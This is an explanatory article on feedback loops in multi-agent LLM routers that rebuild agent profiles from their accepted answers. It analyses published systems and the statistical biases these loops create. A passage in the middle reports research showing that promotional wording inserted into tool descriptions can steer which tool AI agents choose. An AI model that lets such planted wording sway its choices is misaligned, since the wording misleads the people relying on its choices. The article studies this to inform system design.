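# Feedback loops in systems that describe their agents from their own recorded successes

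## Routers, agent profiles and the loop between them

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents divide up work. Each agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, with its own instructions, tools or memory. One agent might answer questions about databases while another reviews code. A router assigns each incoming task to an agent. It has to choose before any agent has answered, so it relies on profiles, which are stored descriptions of what each agent can do. In many systems, a developer writes each profile once, when the agent joins. Some newer systems continually rewrite each profile from the agent's past answers that passed a quality check. This creates a feedback loop, because the router's choices determine which agents produce answers, those answers supply the evidence for the next profiles, and the next profiles guide the router's later choices.

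### What a profile contains

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, has a simple version of these parts. A developer creates a helper, or "subagent", by writing a file with a name, a description, a list of tools, a choice of model and a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any task). Only the name and description are required, and the main model uses the description to decide whether to delegate. *AgentGate* (2026) formalizes the same idea. Each agent's entry in the registry contains a name, a text description of its capability and a schema of the inputs it needs. A quick search narrows the registry to a shortlist, from which the router picks. In both designs, the router chooses an agent by its entry, without access to the agent's inner workings.

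A profile can also consist of numbers. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) keeps an estimate of each agent's competence at each of a set of skills, and its router weighs those estimates against cost. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that holds one set of regression weights per language model and predicts from a request's features how well each model would do on it. Some profiles combine forms, such as a written description backed by a file of past successes. The form affects the loop because a failure can lower a numerical estimate but removes nothing from a file of successes.

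### Why written profiles go stale

In *FlyRoute*, Li, Zhou and Wu (2026) give two reasons for not relying on developers' descriptions of their agents. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, tools and underlying model, and developers keep changing all three. Developers also often cannot say where an agent's competence ends, even when they register it.

Some of these changes are easy to overlook. In Claude Code, a developer can specify a subagent's model by a family name such as "opus", and by default the subagent runs on whichever version that name currently points to. The subagent's model can therefore change while its description stays the same.

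An agent's ability can change even when its model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of user complaints to three changes in the surrounding software. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in the length limit. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the line four days after shipping it. At first, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A team with far less traffic would have been even less likely to notice the problem.

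Nobody has published a count of stale agent profiles, but researchers have counted errors in a close relative, the descriptions of software tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which language models find and call outside tools. As with agent profiles, the model reads a description, not the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%. That figure includes deliberate exaggeration and undisclosed side effects as well as neglect, and it depends on a language model's reading of the code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, found wrong parameter meanings on 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers, a pattern they call "code-first, description-last". Someone can check a tool's description against its code,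 but an agent's abilities show only in its answers, which is the main argument for building profiles from those answers.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose two agents, A and B, handle database questions. A succeeds on 70% of them and B on 90%. A joined the system earlier and has 40 recorded successes, while B has 10. The system has only these records, not the success rates.

A user asks why a nightly backup keeps failing. The router receives the question and both agents' profiles, which include the stored successes most similar to the question. A's success store is larger and happens to contain a close match, so the router sends the question to A. The quality gate, often a second language model, scores A's answer, and the system adds the question and answer to A's success store only if the score meets a threshold. Once enough new successes have accumulated, a language model condenses them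 into a new description of A, which the router uses for the next question. B's profile stays the same because B did not answer.

Four quantities describe the process.

| Symbol | Meaning | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_i | True success rate of agent i on one kind of task | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| s_i | Routing share: the fraction of those tasks that agent i receives | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| g | Probability that the gate accepts a good answer | 1 | 1 |
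| b | Probability that the gate accepts a bad answer | 0 | 0 |

The shares in the table follow from the simple assumption that the router splits tasks in proportion to stored successes (40 to 10). The values of g and b describe a perfect gate, which no real system has. If a gate treats agents differently, g and b need a subscript as well.

Out of N tasks, agent i can expect to add this many entries to its store:

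N × s_i × [g × p_i + b × (1 − p_i)]

With N = 100 and the perfect gate, A adds 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 successes and B adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 18. The weaker agent's store grows about three times as fast as the stronger agent's, although every entry in both is correct. The number of entries depends on how often the router chose an agent as well as how good the agent is. Users get 74 good answers out of 100, but would have got 90 if the router had sent everything to B. The difference of 16 is the regret, the number of successes lost by not always using the best agent.

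System builders accept this risk because the loop often works, though it will carry mistakes forward as readily as improvements. In tests by Li and colleagues, routing accuracy rose from 78.04% to 89.83% as the system rebuilt its profiles from 7,211 queries. They call this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which better profiles improve routing and better routing produces better evidence.

### Partial feedback

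The asymmetry between A and B arises because the system sees results only from the agents it asked, a condition called partial feedback. Statisticians also call it bandit feedback, after a gambler who picks one of a row of slot machines and learns only what that machine pays out. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, point out that most routers train on data that include every model's result for every prompt. A working system has such data only if it asks every agent every question.

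Recommender systems, which pick films or news for users, have the same difficulty. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, note that a user who has never clicked on an item may dislike it or may never have seen it. Likewise, B's file may be thin because B does the work badly or because B has rarely been given it.

Theory gives a rough idea of how much bandit feedback increases regret compared with full information. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a router that chooses among K models over T tasks but can observe results only m times, with m far smaller than T. Each task has d numerical features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithms' regret is at most on the order of dT/√m under full information and dT√(K/m) under bandit feedback. The bandit bound is larger by a factor of √K,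 or about 3.2 for ten models. These are upper bounds, so the gap in practice may be smaller.

Experiments on routers trained with partial feedback have given mixed results. Bao and colleagues trained four versions of their router from scratch under partial feedback, with ten models to choose from. On a public benchmark the four scored between 69.81 and 70.74, about the same as sending every request to one well-chosen model (70.31). Two versions with full information scored 73.54 and 74.05, but the comparison is skewed in their favour because they had been fitted to the benchmark's own prompts and the other four had not. Wei, Yang and colleagues got a more encouraging result. Their router trained on partial feedback averaged 73.57% over five familiar kinds of task, against 63.68% and 65.42% for two routers trained on full information. Partial feedback does the most damage when a router always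 picks the model it currently rates highest. During training, this router instead drew its choices at random from a spread of options, so it kept collecting evidence about models that looked worse.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change. If agent A gains a few successes, its profile grows, the router sends it more tasks, and it gains more successes. In a balancing loop, a change causes something that counteracts it. Suppose a profile records failures as well as successes, and a bad prompt edit cuts A's success rate to 40%. A's record worsens, the router sends it less work, and the edit affects fewer users. A rule that gives extra tasks to agents with little in their profiles is also balancing, since those tasks add to the profiles until the rule no longer applies.

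How strongly the reinforcing loop acts depends on the router's rule. In the example, a router that splits the 100 tasks in proportion to recorded successes sends 80 to A and 20 to B. Afterwards A has 96 successes on file and B has 28, so A's lead has grown from 30 to 68. But A's share of the total has fallen from 80% to about 77%, because B succeeds at a higher rate, so the router will now send B slightly more work. With the same agents and gate, a router that always picks the fuller profile produces lock-in. It sends all 100 tasks to A, which ends with 110 successes while B stays at 10, and the record can never show that B was better.

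Engineers also call reinforcing loops "positive" and balancing loops "negative", which can mislead. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a positive loop need not be desirable, and that it need not be unstable either, because a limit somewhere in the system can bring it to rest. An agent's routing share cannot exceed 100%, so a reinforcing loop in a router will usually settle, though it may settle on the wrong agent.

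Pagan and colleagues sort loops by the part of the system that a decision alters:

- A sampling loop changes who turns up. Speakers whom a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it.
- An individual loop changes the person or thing under judgement, as when recommended articles shift a reader's opinions.
- A feature loop changes the measurements, as when a repaid loan raises a credit score.
- An outcome loop changes the result. A high interest rate makes default more likely.
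- A model loop changes the data from which the system learns. An employer finds out only about the skills of the people it hired.

Rebuilding profiles from accepted answers is a model loop. If the agents have memories and improve with practice, there is also an individual loop, because routing then changes p_i itself as well as its estimate.

Simulations by the same researchers suggest what to expect from a model loop. In one, a recommender learned only from users to whom it had shown an item. Its errors soon vanished for a group with strong interest in the item but persisted for a group with weaker interest. The second group's errors eventually shrank, but only because noisy measurements occasionally put one of its members over the threshold for being shown the item. In another simulation, this time of a feature loop, a systematic underestimate of one group disappeared, so a feedback loop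 can remove a bias as well as entrench one.

### Beliefs, abilities and wording

B's share of the database questions could drop from 20% to 5% for three different reasons, and the drop would look the same in each case.

B may still succeed 90% of the time even when the evidence suggests otherwise, which leaves the system with a wrong estimate of B. This can happen by chance, since an agent with a 90% success rate will succeed at three or fewer of five tasks about one time in twelve. A faulty gate or an unrepresentative set of tasks can have the same effect.

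B's ability may really have changed, for example because someone edited its prompt or replaced its model, so that p_B is now 0.6. In that case, the old profile was right when the system compiled it, and B's lower share is the correct response.

Alternatively, only the wording of B's description may have changed, while B's ability and record of successes stayed the same. Strong evidence shows that wording alone can change which agent gets a task. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools with the same function and edited the description of one. Adding a single sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged its use whenever possible gave it more than seven times the usage of the unedited tool, with both GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A combination of edits gave it more than eleven times the usage.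 Across ten models, however, rewriting a description in a professional or casual tone made little difference. These results come from 2025 models and promotional edits, but honest improvements work too. Wang and colleagues found that among servers with equivalent functions, one whose description met their quality standard won 72% of selections, against a baseline of 20%. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises developers that "Reviews code for security issues before commits" routes better than "security expert".

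The cause matters because the remedies conflict. If the wrong belief came from bad luck, the system should run more trials of B and pool them with all the old ones. If B's ability has changed, the old trials are misleading, and the system should give them less weight or drop them. If the wording of B's description is at fault, more trials will help only if they lead to a better description, and restoring the previous text may be enough.

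## Systems that rebuild agent profiles from routed work

Two published systems show the loop in detail. In FlyRoute, which Li and colleagues built at Huawei, a central router reads written profiles and stored successes. *AgentNet*, by Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025), has no central router, and its agents pass tasks to one another by comparing lists of numbers. Both systems improved in their developers' tests, but the test conditions were much easier than those a long-running service with many overlapping agents would face. Other recent systems count failures, give old results less weight over time, or gather their evidence separately from users' tasks.

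### How FlyRoute builds a profile

A FlyRoute profile has three parts: the developer's description, a learned description that starts empty, and a success store.

1. A developer registers an agent with a name, a short description and a few example queries (five in the experiments). The examples become the first entries in the agent's success store.
2. When a user's query arrives, a search finds the 20 entries in each agent's store that best match its wording. The search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.
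3. The router, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, reads these entries together with each agent's current description and chooses an agent.
4. While it is learning, the system also sends the query to as many as two agents that the router did not choose, favouring those with few stored successes.
5. Every agent that received the query answers it, and a model acting as judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.7 or higher, the query, answer and score enter that agent's store. The system discards the rest.
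6. After every 20 new entries for an agent, a language model writes a new description of at most 500 characters, in Chinese. It works from the developer's description, the previous learned description if there is one, and up to 30 of the agent's recent successful queries. The router then reads the new text in place of the old.

The same model, Qwen3-8B, routes questions, judges answers and rewrites agent profiles. If it misinterprets some kind of question, it may send the question to the wrong agent, accept a poor answer and then describe that agent wrongly.

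The prompts for routing and rewriting list past queries without their answers or scores, so an answer that scored 0.70 counts as much as one that scored 0.95. Rewriting shifts the description towards recent work, but the store never drops entries, so the router still searches every one the judge has accepted.

### FlyRoute's results

Li and colleagues tested FlyRoute with four agents, one for each of four product areas in a developer-support service. They replayed 7,211 logged questions in chronological order and measured routing accuracy on 1,298 others. Each test question was labeled with one correct agent. Accuracy is the percentage of test questions for which the router chose that agent, regardless of the quality of the agent's answer.

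| Product area | Descriptions only | With five seed queries per agent | After 500 questions | After 1,000 | After 2,000 | After 4,000 | After 7,211 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Services | 93.61 | 82.30 | 93.61 | 92.79 | 91.80 | 93.77 | 94.26 |
| AI Accelerator | 62.33 | 78.42 | 83.56 | 85.62 | 86.64 | 86.99 | 88.70 |
| Server Hardware | 37.41 | 69.05 | 64.63 | 68.71 | 72.11 | 78.57 | 81.29 |
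| Mobile OS | 77.45 | 77.45 | 84.31 | 85.29 | 86.27 | 89.22 | 91.18 |
| All four | 72.57 | 78.04 | 84.05 | 85.13 | 85.75 | 88.44 | 89.83 |

The seed queries raised overall accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The loop then added another 11.8 points, about half of them in the first 500 questions.

The overall figure hides a drop in accuracy on Server Hardware, from 69.05% to 64.63% over those first 500 questions, or from 203 correct choices to 190 out of 294. Accuracy on Cloud Services rose from 82.30% to 93.61% over the same period. Server Hardware was still just below its starting point after 1,000 questions and above it after 2,000. Li and colleagues do not test why this happened.

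A reinforcing loop is one possible cause. Cloud Services is by far the largest area, with 3,631 of the 7,211 replayed questions, so its success store probably grew fastest. A larger store would give the router closer matches for the Cloud agent on borderline questions, including some that belonged to Server Hardware. However, the router was already biased towards Cloud Services when it used descriptions alone, scoring 93.61% there and only 37.41% on Server Hardware. The seed queries reduced that bias, and the first 500 questions may have partly restored it.

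The dip could also have come from an early rewrite that described the Server Hardware agent badly, and a net loss of 13 questions in one run may be partly chance. Knowing which agents received the 104 misrouted Server Hardware questions would help identify the cause, as would testing whether the dip recurs when all four areas supply equal numbers of questions.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and replayed all the questions to see which parts mattered. "Novelty weighting" in the table is a term in the exploration rule that favours queries unlike those already recorded for an agent.

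| Version | Overall | Cloud Services | AI Accelerator | Server Hardware | Mobile OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.83 | 94.26 | 88.70 | 81.29 | 91.18 |
| No novelty weighting | 89.06 | 94.43 | 88.36 | 79.59 | 86.27 |
| No rewriting | 89.29 | 94.43 | 86.99 | 81.63 | 87.25 |
| No exploration | 88.52 | 93.44 | 88.70 | 77.89 | 89.22 |
| No judge (every answer accepted) | 88.44 | 91.15 | 91.44 | 79.93 | 88.24 |

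None of these parts accounts for much of the gain. Of the 1,298 test questions, the system answered 18 fewer correctly without the judge, 17 fewer without exploration and seven fewer without rewriting. Another run could easily rank the three parts differently. Some of the larger drops within an area reflect only a few questions. For example, without rewriting, accuracy on Mobile OS fell by 3.93 points, which is four questions out of 102. Every version kept the growing collection of past queries and the search through it, and these probably account for most of the gain. Li and colleagues note that once the stores are large, the retrieved queries already provide much of the information the descriptions would add.

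The version without exploration reached 88.52%, so lock-in evidently did little damage in this test. But lock-in has few chances to arise among four agents with separate product areas. A question about phone software usually contains words that identify the right agent, regardless of how the router assigned earlier questions.

It is also hard to tell how much the labels helped the router. Li and colleagues state that the labels serve only for evaluation, yet their router prompt calls the retrieved examples successful queries with "their supervising route label". This could mean the annotators' label, which would have given the router help that a live system would lack, or only the agent whose store holds the query, which would not.

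### AgentNet: profiles without a central router

In Yang and colleagues' AgentNet, every agent has its own router and its own executor, which does the work. An agent's profile is a capability vector, a list of numbers for abilities such as reasoning and language. The system handles each task in four steps.

1. The system converts the task's description into a vector of required abilities and gives the task to the agent with the most similar capability vector.
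2. That agent's router looks up similar steps from its own past tasks, then decides whether to carry out the task, split it or forward it. A forwarded task goes to the closest match among the other agents, and no agent handles the same task twice.
3. Afterwards, the system updates the capability vectors of the agents that took part and the weights of the links between agents that worked together.
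4. It removes any link whose weight has fallen to a set threshold or below.

Both updates in step 3 are decaying averages:

new c_i = β × old c_i + (1 − β) × Δc_i

new w_ij = α × old w_ij + (1 − α) × S_ij

Here c_i is agent i's capability vector and Δc_i is the ability it showed in the latest task. The weight of the link from agent i to agent j is w_ij, and S_ij measures the success of the work that i passed to j. The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1 and determine how quickly old results lose influence. If β is 0.9, for example, the vector from ten updates ago makes up 35% of the current one, and the one from 20 updates ago makes up 12%. An agent that takes no part in any task keeps the same vector, however outdated it is.

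Links start with a weight of 1.00. If α is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, seven complete failures in a row remove a link. The published algorithm has no step for retrying a removed link. If agents route work only over existing links, the pair never works together again, so the weight never changes and the link never returns. It is unclear whether they do, because the algorithm's forwarding step compares all the other agents by similarity without checking the links.

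A failure may have little effect on how well an agent's capability vector matches later tasks. Yang and colleagues calculate Δc_i from the operations that the agent completed successfully and the quality of the results. If a complete failure contributes nothing to Δc_i, every number in the vector shrinks by the factor β. The effect on matching depends on the measure of similarity, which they do not specify. Cosine similarity, a common choice, compares only the proportions between the numbers, so the shrunken vector would match the next task exactly as well as before.

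Each agent also keeps a memory of steps from past tasks. Unlike FlyRoute's success store, this memory has a fixed size. When it is full, a language model chooses the least useful entry for deletion, based on how recent and unusual each entry is and how often the agent has used it.

### What AgentNet's learning phase adds

Yang and colleagues compared AgentNet with and without a learning phase, using three agents running GPT-4o-mini. Learning raised accuracy from 77.86% to 85.00% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, from 76% to 86% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and from 23% to 32% on API-Bank, which tests software tool use.

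These are gains of 10 questions out of 140, 10 out of 100 and 9 out of 100. Any one of them could be due to chance, but three in the same direction are more convincing. The API-Bank gain is the least certain, because AgentNet scores 29% in the paper's main results with the same model and number of agents.

Better routing may explain only part of the improvement. The learning phase also fills the agents' memories with worked steps to imitate, so the agents may have improved too. Such examples can help a great deal even without routing. Synapse, a method that shows a single agent complete solutions to past problems, scored 77.14% on MATH with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 31.43% when the model answered directly.

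In a further test on BBH, picking the next agent at random did less harm than deciding at random whether to forward, split or carry out a task. This suggests that the choice of agent was not the most important decision. To isolate the value of the profiles, an experiment would have to keep the memories and freeze the capability vectors.

### Designs that count failures

*MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) records a success rate for each agent on each of five kinds of task. After an agent answers, its rate moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if the answer was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. A rate of 0.80 becomes 0.82 after a success and 0.72 after a failure. Results more than a few dozen tasks old have little effect on the rate.

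MetaCogAgent offers tasks to its agents in rotation, but this doesn't guarantee fresh evidence about each agent, because an agent can pass a task on. An agent's score for a task is 60% its stated confidence and 40% its recorded success rate, and it hands the task over if the score is below a threshold. The threshold is normally 0.5 and rises when the confidence and the recorded rate differ by more than 0.3. For example, if an agent with a recorded rate of 0.2 states a confidence of 0.9, its score is 0.62 and the threshold rises to 0.64, so the task goes to another agent if one is confident enough. The first agent's recorded rate then stays at 0.2, even if the agent has improved.

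In a test with 700 tasks and three GPT-4 agents, freezing the profiles lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 79.2%. Wang and Shu also varied how fast old results faded. Accuracy was 80.6% when the rate moved by a hundredth each time and 80.3% when it moved by three tenths. The agents did not change during the test, so it could not show the main advantage of fading.

*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) keeps separate counts of successes and failures for each agent, skill and context. A context combines a task's difficulty, whether its steps depend on one another and whether it needs tools. The system ranks agents by their average success rate minus half its standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the average is.

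This penalty works against agents with short records. Suppose agent A has 32 successes and 8 failures, while agent B has 5 successes and 1 failure. Leaving aside the system's starting assumptions, B has the higher average, 0.83 against 0.80. After the penalty, A scores 0.769 and B scores 0.763, so A gets the task and B's record stays short. The penalty protects users from agents that have merely been lucky, but it also prevents the system from collecting the evidence needed to show that B is better.

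Even so, Qiao's design did better than fixed profiles, scoring 44.2% against 38.1% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 31.4% against 22.3% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. These differences combine the effects of updating profiles and separating contexts.

A cruder record can be enough to handle agents that are bad at everything. *Augmented Runtime Collaboration for Self-Organizing Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents BiRouter, which gives each agent a single credit score. After each task, a language model judges the agent's work and multiplies the score by a factor. BiRouter then multiplies this score by the agent's relevance to the task and converts the results into probabilities.

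The researchers tested the credit scores by adding as many deliberately unreliable agents as ordinary ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 92.37% with credit scores and 84.79% without them. The gap had been less than two points before the unreliable agents joined. A single score for all work would be less useful for an agent that is good at databases and bad at code review.

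BiRouter's formula also gives discredited agents a chance to recover. An agent whose combined score has fallen to 0 is still about half as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.7, though choosing it leads to some bad answers.

### Evidence from separate trials

Some designs weaken the feedback loop by collecting evidence about agents before the router's preferences can affect it. In *The Wealth of Agents*, Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) train a router on a pool of 54 specialist agents with overlapping skills. Each agent comes with a description that often overstates its abilities, as one written by a developer competing for work might.

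During training, the researchers instruct the router to prefer agents that have received fewer requests. A language model compares the agents' replies with the correct answers, ranks the agents and notes their strengths and weaknesses. A statistical method then merges these rankings into one. On GAIA, the system scored 61.0% when the router had only the descriptions and about 70% after training.

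*SkillOrchestra* separates learning from use more fully. Before deployment, its developers run the same tasks with different agents and count each agent's successes and failures on each skill. The paper reports that the resulting router spread its work over several models, while Router-R1, a router trained by reinforcement learning, sent 98% of its calls to a single large model.

In *PPAI* (2026), an updated agent answers a fixed set of queries again, calculates a new capability vector from them and sends it to the other agents. Its profile therefore does not depend on how much work it has been getting. However, the fixed queries may come to differ from what users ask.

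### What the experiments leave untested

FlyRoute was tested with four agents in different product areas and AgentNet with between three and nine agents, so neither experiment involved many similar agents. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right agent among hundreds or thousands is a harder problem. FlyRoute's measure of accuracy would not suit a large pool of similar agents, because it allows only one correct agent per question. If two agents could answer a question, the measure could not show whether the router had settled on the worse one.

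The experiment by Hanjie and colleagues with 54 overlapping specialists comes closer, but their router learned from correct answers and was instructed to spread the work. So it does not show what happens when a router chooses among that many agents based on its own record.

Neither experiment changed an agent partway through, although Li and colleagues cite frequent changes to agents as one reason for building FlyRoute. They acknowledge that it has no explicit way to detect such changes. If a prompt edit made an agent worse at some task, the router's search would still find the agent's old successes in the store.

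The tests were also short and closely supervised. AgentNet learned from at most 700 tasks per benchmark. FlyRoute replayed a fixed log, so poor routing could not drive users away or change what they asked next. An error that took months to build up would not have appeared in either test.

The table compares the designs on the choices that most affect the loop.

| Design | What it records | Do failures count? | Does it explore? | Do old results fade? |
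|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyRoute | Accepted answers and a written description | No | Yes, while learning | Not in the store; partly in the description |
| AgentNet | Capability vectors, link weights and past steps | Yes for links; unclear for capabilities | No specific rule | Yes |
| MetaCogAgent | Success rate by kind of task | Yes | Partly, by offering tasks in rotation | Yes |
| CADMAS-CTX | Successes and failures by skill and context | Yes | No; it penalises uncertainty | No |
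| BiRouter | One credit score per agent | Yes | Partly, through random choice | No |
| Hanjie and colleagues | A ranking and notes on strengths and weaknesses | Yes | Yes, during training | No specific rule |
| *SkillOrchestra* | Successes and failures by skill | Yes | Before deployment | No |

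## What a record of successes leaves out

A success store such as FlyRoute's grows with the amount of work an agent receives as well as with its skill, so an agent with a longer list of successes is not necessarily better. The list also omits most of the information needed to tell which agent is better.

### Volume and skill in a single count

With a perfect quality gate, the earlier formula for an agent's new entries reduces to

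n_i × p_i

where n_i is the number of tasks that agent i received and p_i is its true success rate. Take agents A and B from the earlier example, and suppose the router sends 900 of 1,000 database questions to A.

| Agent | Tasks received | True success rate | Stored successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 70% | 630 |
| B | 100 | 90% | 90 |

A's store is seven times as large as B's, although B is the better agent. A's 630 recorded successes could equally come from succeeding on 70% of 900 questions, 90% of 700 or 50% of 1,260. With success rates of 70% for A and 90% for B, B's store will grow faster than A's only if B receives more than 43.75% of the questions (0.7 ÷ 1.6).

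*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves that an agent's expected number of successes equals its true success rate times the expected number of tasks it receives, even in a feedback loop where earlier results determine who gets the next task. A router that favours agents with large stores of recorded successes is therefore partly favouring those it has already sent more tasks.

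Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, tested a volume rule, which gives each kind of work to whichever option already handles most of it. They used a log of video recommendations that records both clicks and likes, and counted the likes lost compared with the best possible assignment. The volume rule lost 1.94 likes per 1,000 requests, and choosing by the average click score in the log lost 1.76. The difference between these two could be due to chance. Their own method, which also scored a random sample of requests afresh, lost 1.57.

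### Failures, untried tasks and chosen tasks

The store drops failures, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent attempted. B's 90 successes could have come from 100 tasks or from 900. This affects FlyRoute's exploration rule, which sends extra questions to agents whose ability is uncertain. Li and colleagues measure that uncertainty as 1/(1 + √m), where m is the number of stored successes. An agent with five successes scores 0.31 whether it made five attempts or fifty. An agent that fails every question keeps its five seed examples and stays at 0.31, so the rule continues to treat it as untested however many questions it fails.

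Because of partial feedback, a question that went to A also leaves no trace in B's profile.

Even the tasks that an agent did receive can mislead, because the router did not assign them at random. For example, half of all database questions might be simple and half hard, but the router might give A most of the simple ones.

| Agent | Success on simple questions | Success on hard questions | Hard questions as a share of its work | Recorded success rate | Success rate on an even mix |
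|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 10% | 86% | 70% |
| B | 100% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 90% |

Agent B is better than agent A at both kinds of question, yet A has the higher recorded success rate. If a router sends each agent only tasks that resemble its past successes, the agent's record will also overstate how well it would do on other tasks.

To measure how much this kind of selection lowers quality, Khosravi and Huo replayed a benchmark on which every model's score for every prompt was known. When they picked models from the log of a selective router, average quality fell 0.0499 short of the best affordable choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall dropped to 0.0338 when they ran a random sample of requests on some of the models and corrected the log accordingly.

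### The selective labels problem

The same gaps appear wherever a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. Judges choose whom to release, partly on grounds that nobody records, so released defendants are not a random sample, and a model that predicts well for them may be wrong about those in jail. In routing, sending a task to an agent corresponds to releasing a defendant.

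Without further assumptions, data with missing outcomes can only place an unseen success rate within a range. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this for lending, where a bank has repayment data only on the loans it granted. The range widens with the share of applicants whom the loan officers refused but a new system would accept.

We can apply this to A and B, supposing the system has kept their failures. B succeeded on 90 of the 1,000 questions, failed on 10 and never saw the other 900, so its success rate over all 1,000 could be anything from 9% to 99%. A's must be between 63% and 73%. Because B's range contains all of A's, we cannot tell from the record which agent is better unless B's 100 questions were a fair sample.

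Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid part of the problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The method starts with a lenient judge's cases, because most of their outcomes are known. The model then selects more defendants to hold until it is as strict as a harsher judge, and the researchers compare its results with that judge's. A system with one router has no second router to compare it with. Its advantages over a court are that its developers can log everything the router read and send the same question to another agent.

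Complete logs are not enough by themselves. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) trains a router on data that contain only one model's result per query. Its method assumes that the recorded features account for any link between the old router's choices and the models' results. It also assumes that every model had some chance of receiving every kind of query, which is false if the old router always picked the agent that looked best. Finally, it assumes that the result of one query does not depend on which models received the others, which is false for agents that learn from their own past work. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* likewise argues that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, even when the data include every relevant factor.

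### Why recorded success rates are still biased

Keeping failures turns each count into a success rate. That rate can still be wrong on average, even if the gate is perfect and all the tasks are alike, because the router uses early results to decide whether to collect more.

Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.5 and gets a second task only if it succeeds on the first.

| First task | Second task | Probability | Recorded average |
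|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | None | 0.50 | 0 |
| Success | Failure | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Success | Success | 0.25 | 1 |

The expected recorded average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375. Every entry is correct, but an agent that starts badly keeps its bad average, while one that starts well gets another task that may lower its average.

Pooling the records removes the bias. A hundred such agents would receive about 150 tasks and succeed on about 75, which is 50%. The error arises when each agent is judged on its own average, as it is in a profile. Shin and colleagues give the exact size:

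bias = −Cov(recorded average, number of tasks) / expected number of tasks

The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tasks is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that, under two conditions, the expected average of every option is at or below its true mean. It equals the true mean only if the number of times the system tries an option does not depend on that option's own results.

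- **Exploit.** If the system would choose an agent with a given average, it would also choose that agent with a higher average from the same number of tasks, all else being equal.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the system does not choose an agent, that agent's results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

With only two agents, the first condition is enough. Several standard bandit rules meet both conditions, including always picking the option with the highest average, and usually picking it but occasionally choosing at random.

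The bias can be large and lasting. In one of Nie and colleagues' simulations, two options had true means of 1.0 and 0.75, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A rule that always picked the option with the higher average so far left the averages too low by 0.29 after eight draws and by 0.20 after 1,000, because it had stopped picking whichever option had the lower average. When one choice in ten was random, the initial bias was 0.25, but it nearly disappeared in long runs.

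The theorem applies when the agent and the time of examination are both chosen in advance. Shin and colleagues show that the bias can be upward when the results influence either choice. Suppose a developer tests an agent with a true success rate of 0.5 and stops at its first success. The expected success rate in its record is 0.69. Choosing the agent with the best record has a similar effect. If ten agents all have a true rate of 0.5 and each tries five tasks, the best record among them will average about 83%. A router that relies on this figure will overestimate how well the chosen agent will do on later tasks.

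The direction of the bias can change again for agents that a developer has dropped. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) considers a company that tests prototypes and keeps each one whose average crosses a threshold. A prototype's average is too high over all possible outcomes, but too low among the prototypes that the company discards. A developer who retires agents with poor records should therefore expect them to be somewhat better than those records suggest.

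It is uncertain how far these theorems apply to a language model that reads profiles. A change to one agent's description might alter the model's choice between two others, which would break the second condition. FlyRoute's uncertainty score also works against the first condition, because it falls as an agent's successes accumulate. It is safer to conclude that recorded averages will be biased whenever results influence routing, and that the direction of the bias depends on the routing rule.

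### How silence comes to look like inability

When profiles consist of text and examples, missing evidence affects the router more directly. Suppose one database question in a hundred concerns backups, and A and B have received 900 and 100 questions as before. Although B answers 90% of backup questions correctly, there is about a 40% chance that its store contains no successful backup question. For A, the chance is about 0.2%. When a user asks about a backup, the search will almost always find a close match for A and will often find none for B.

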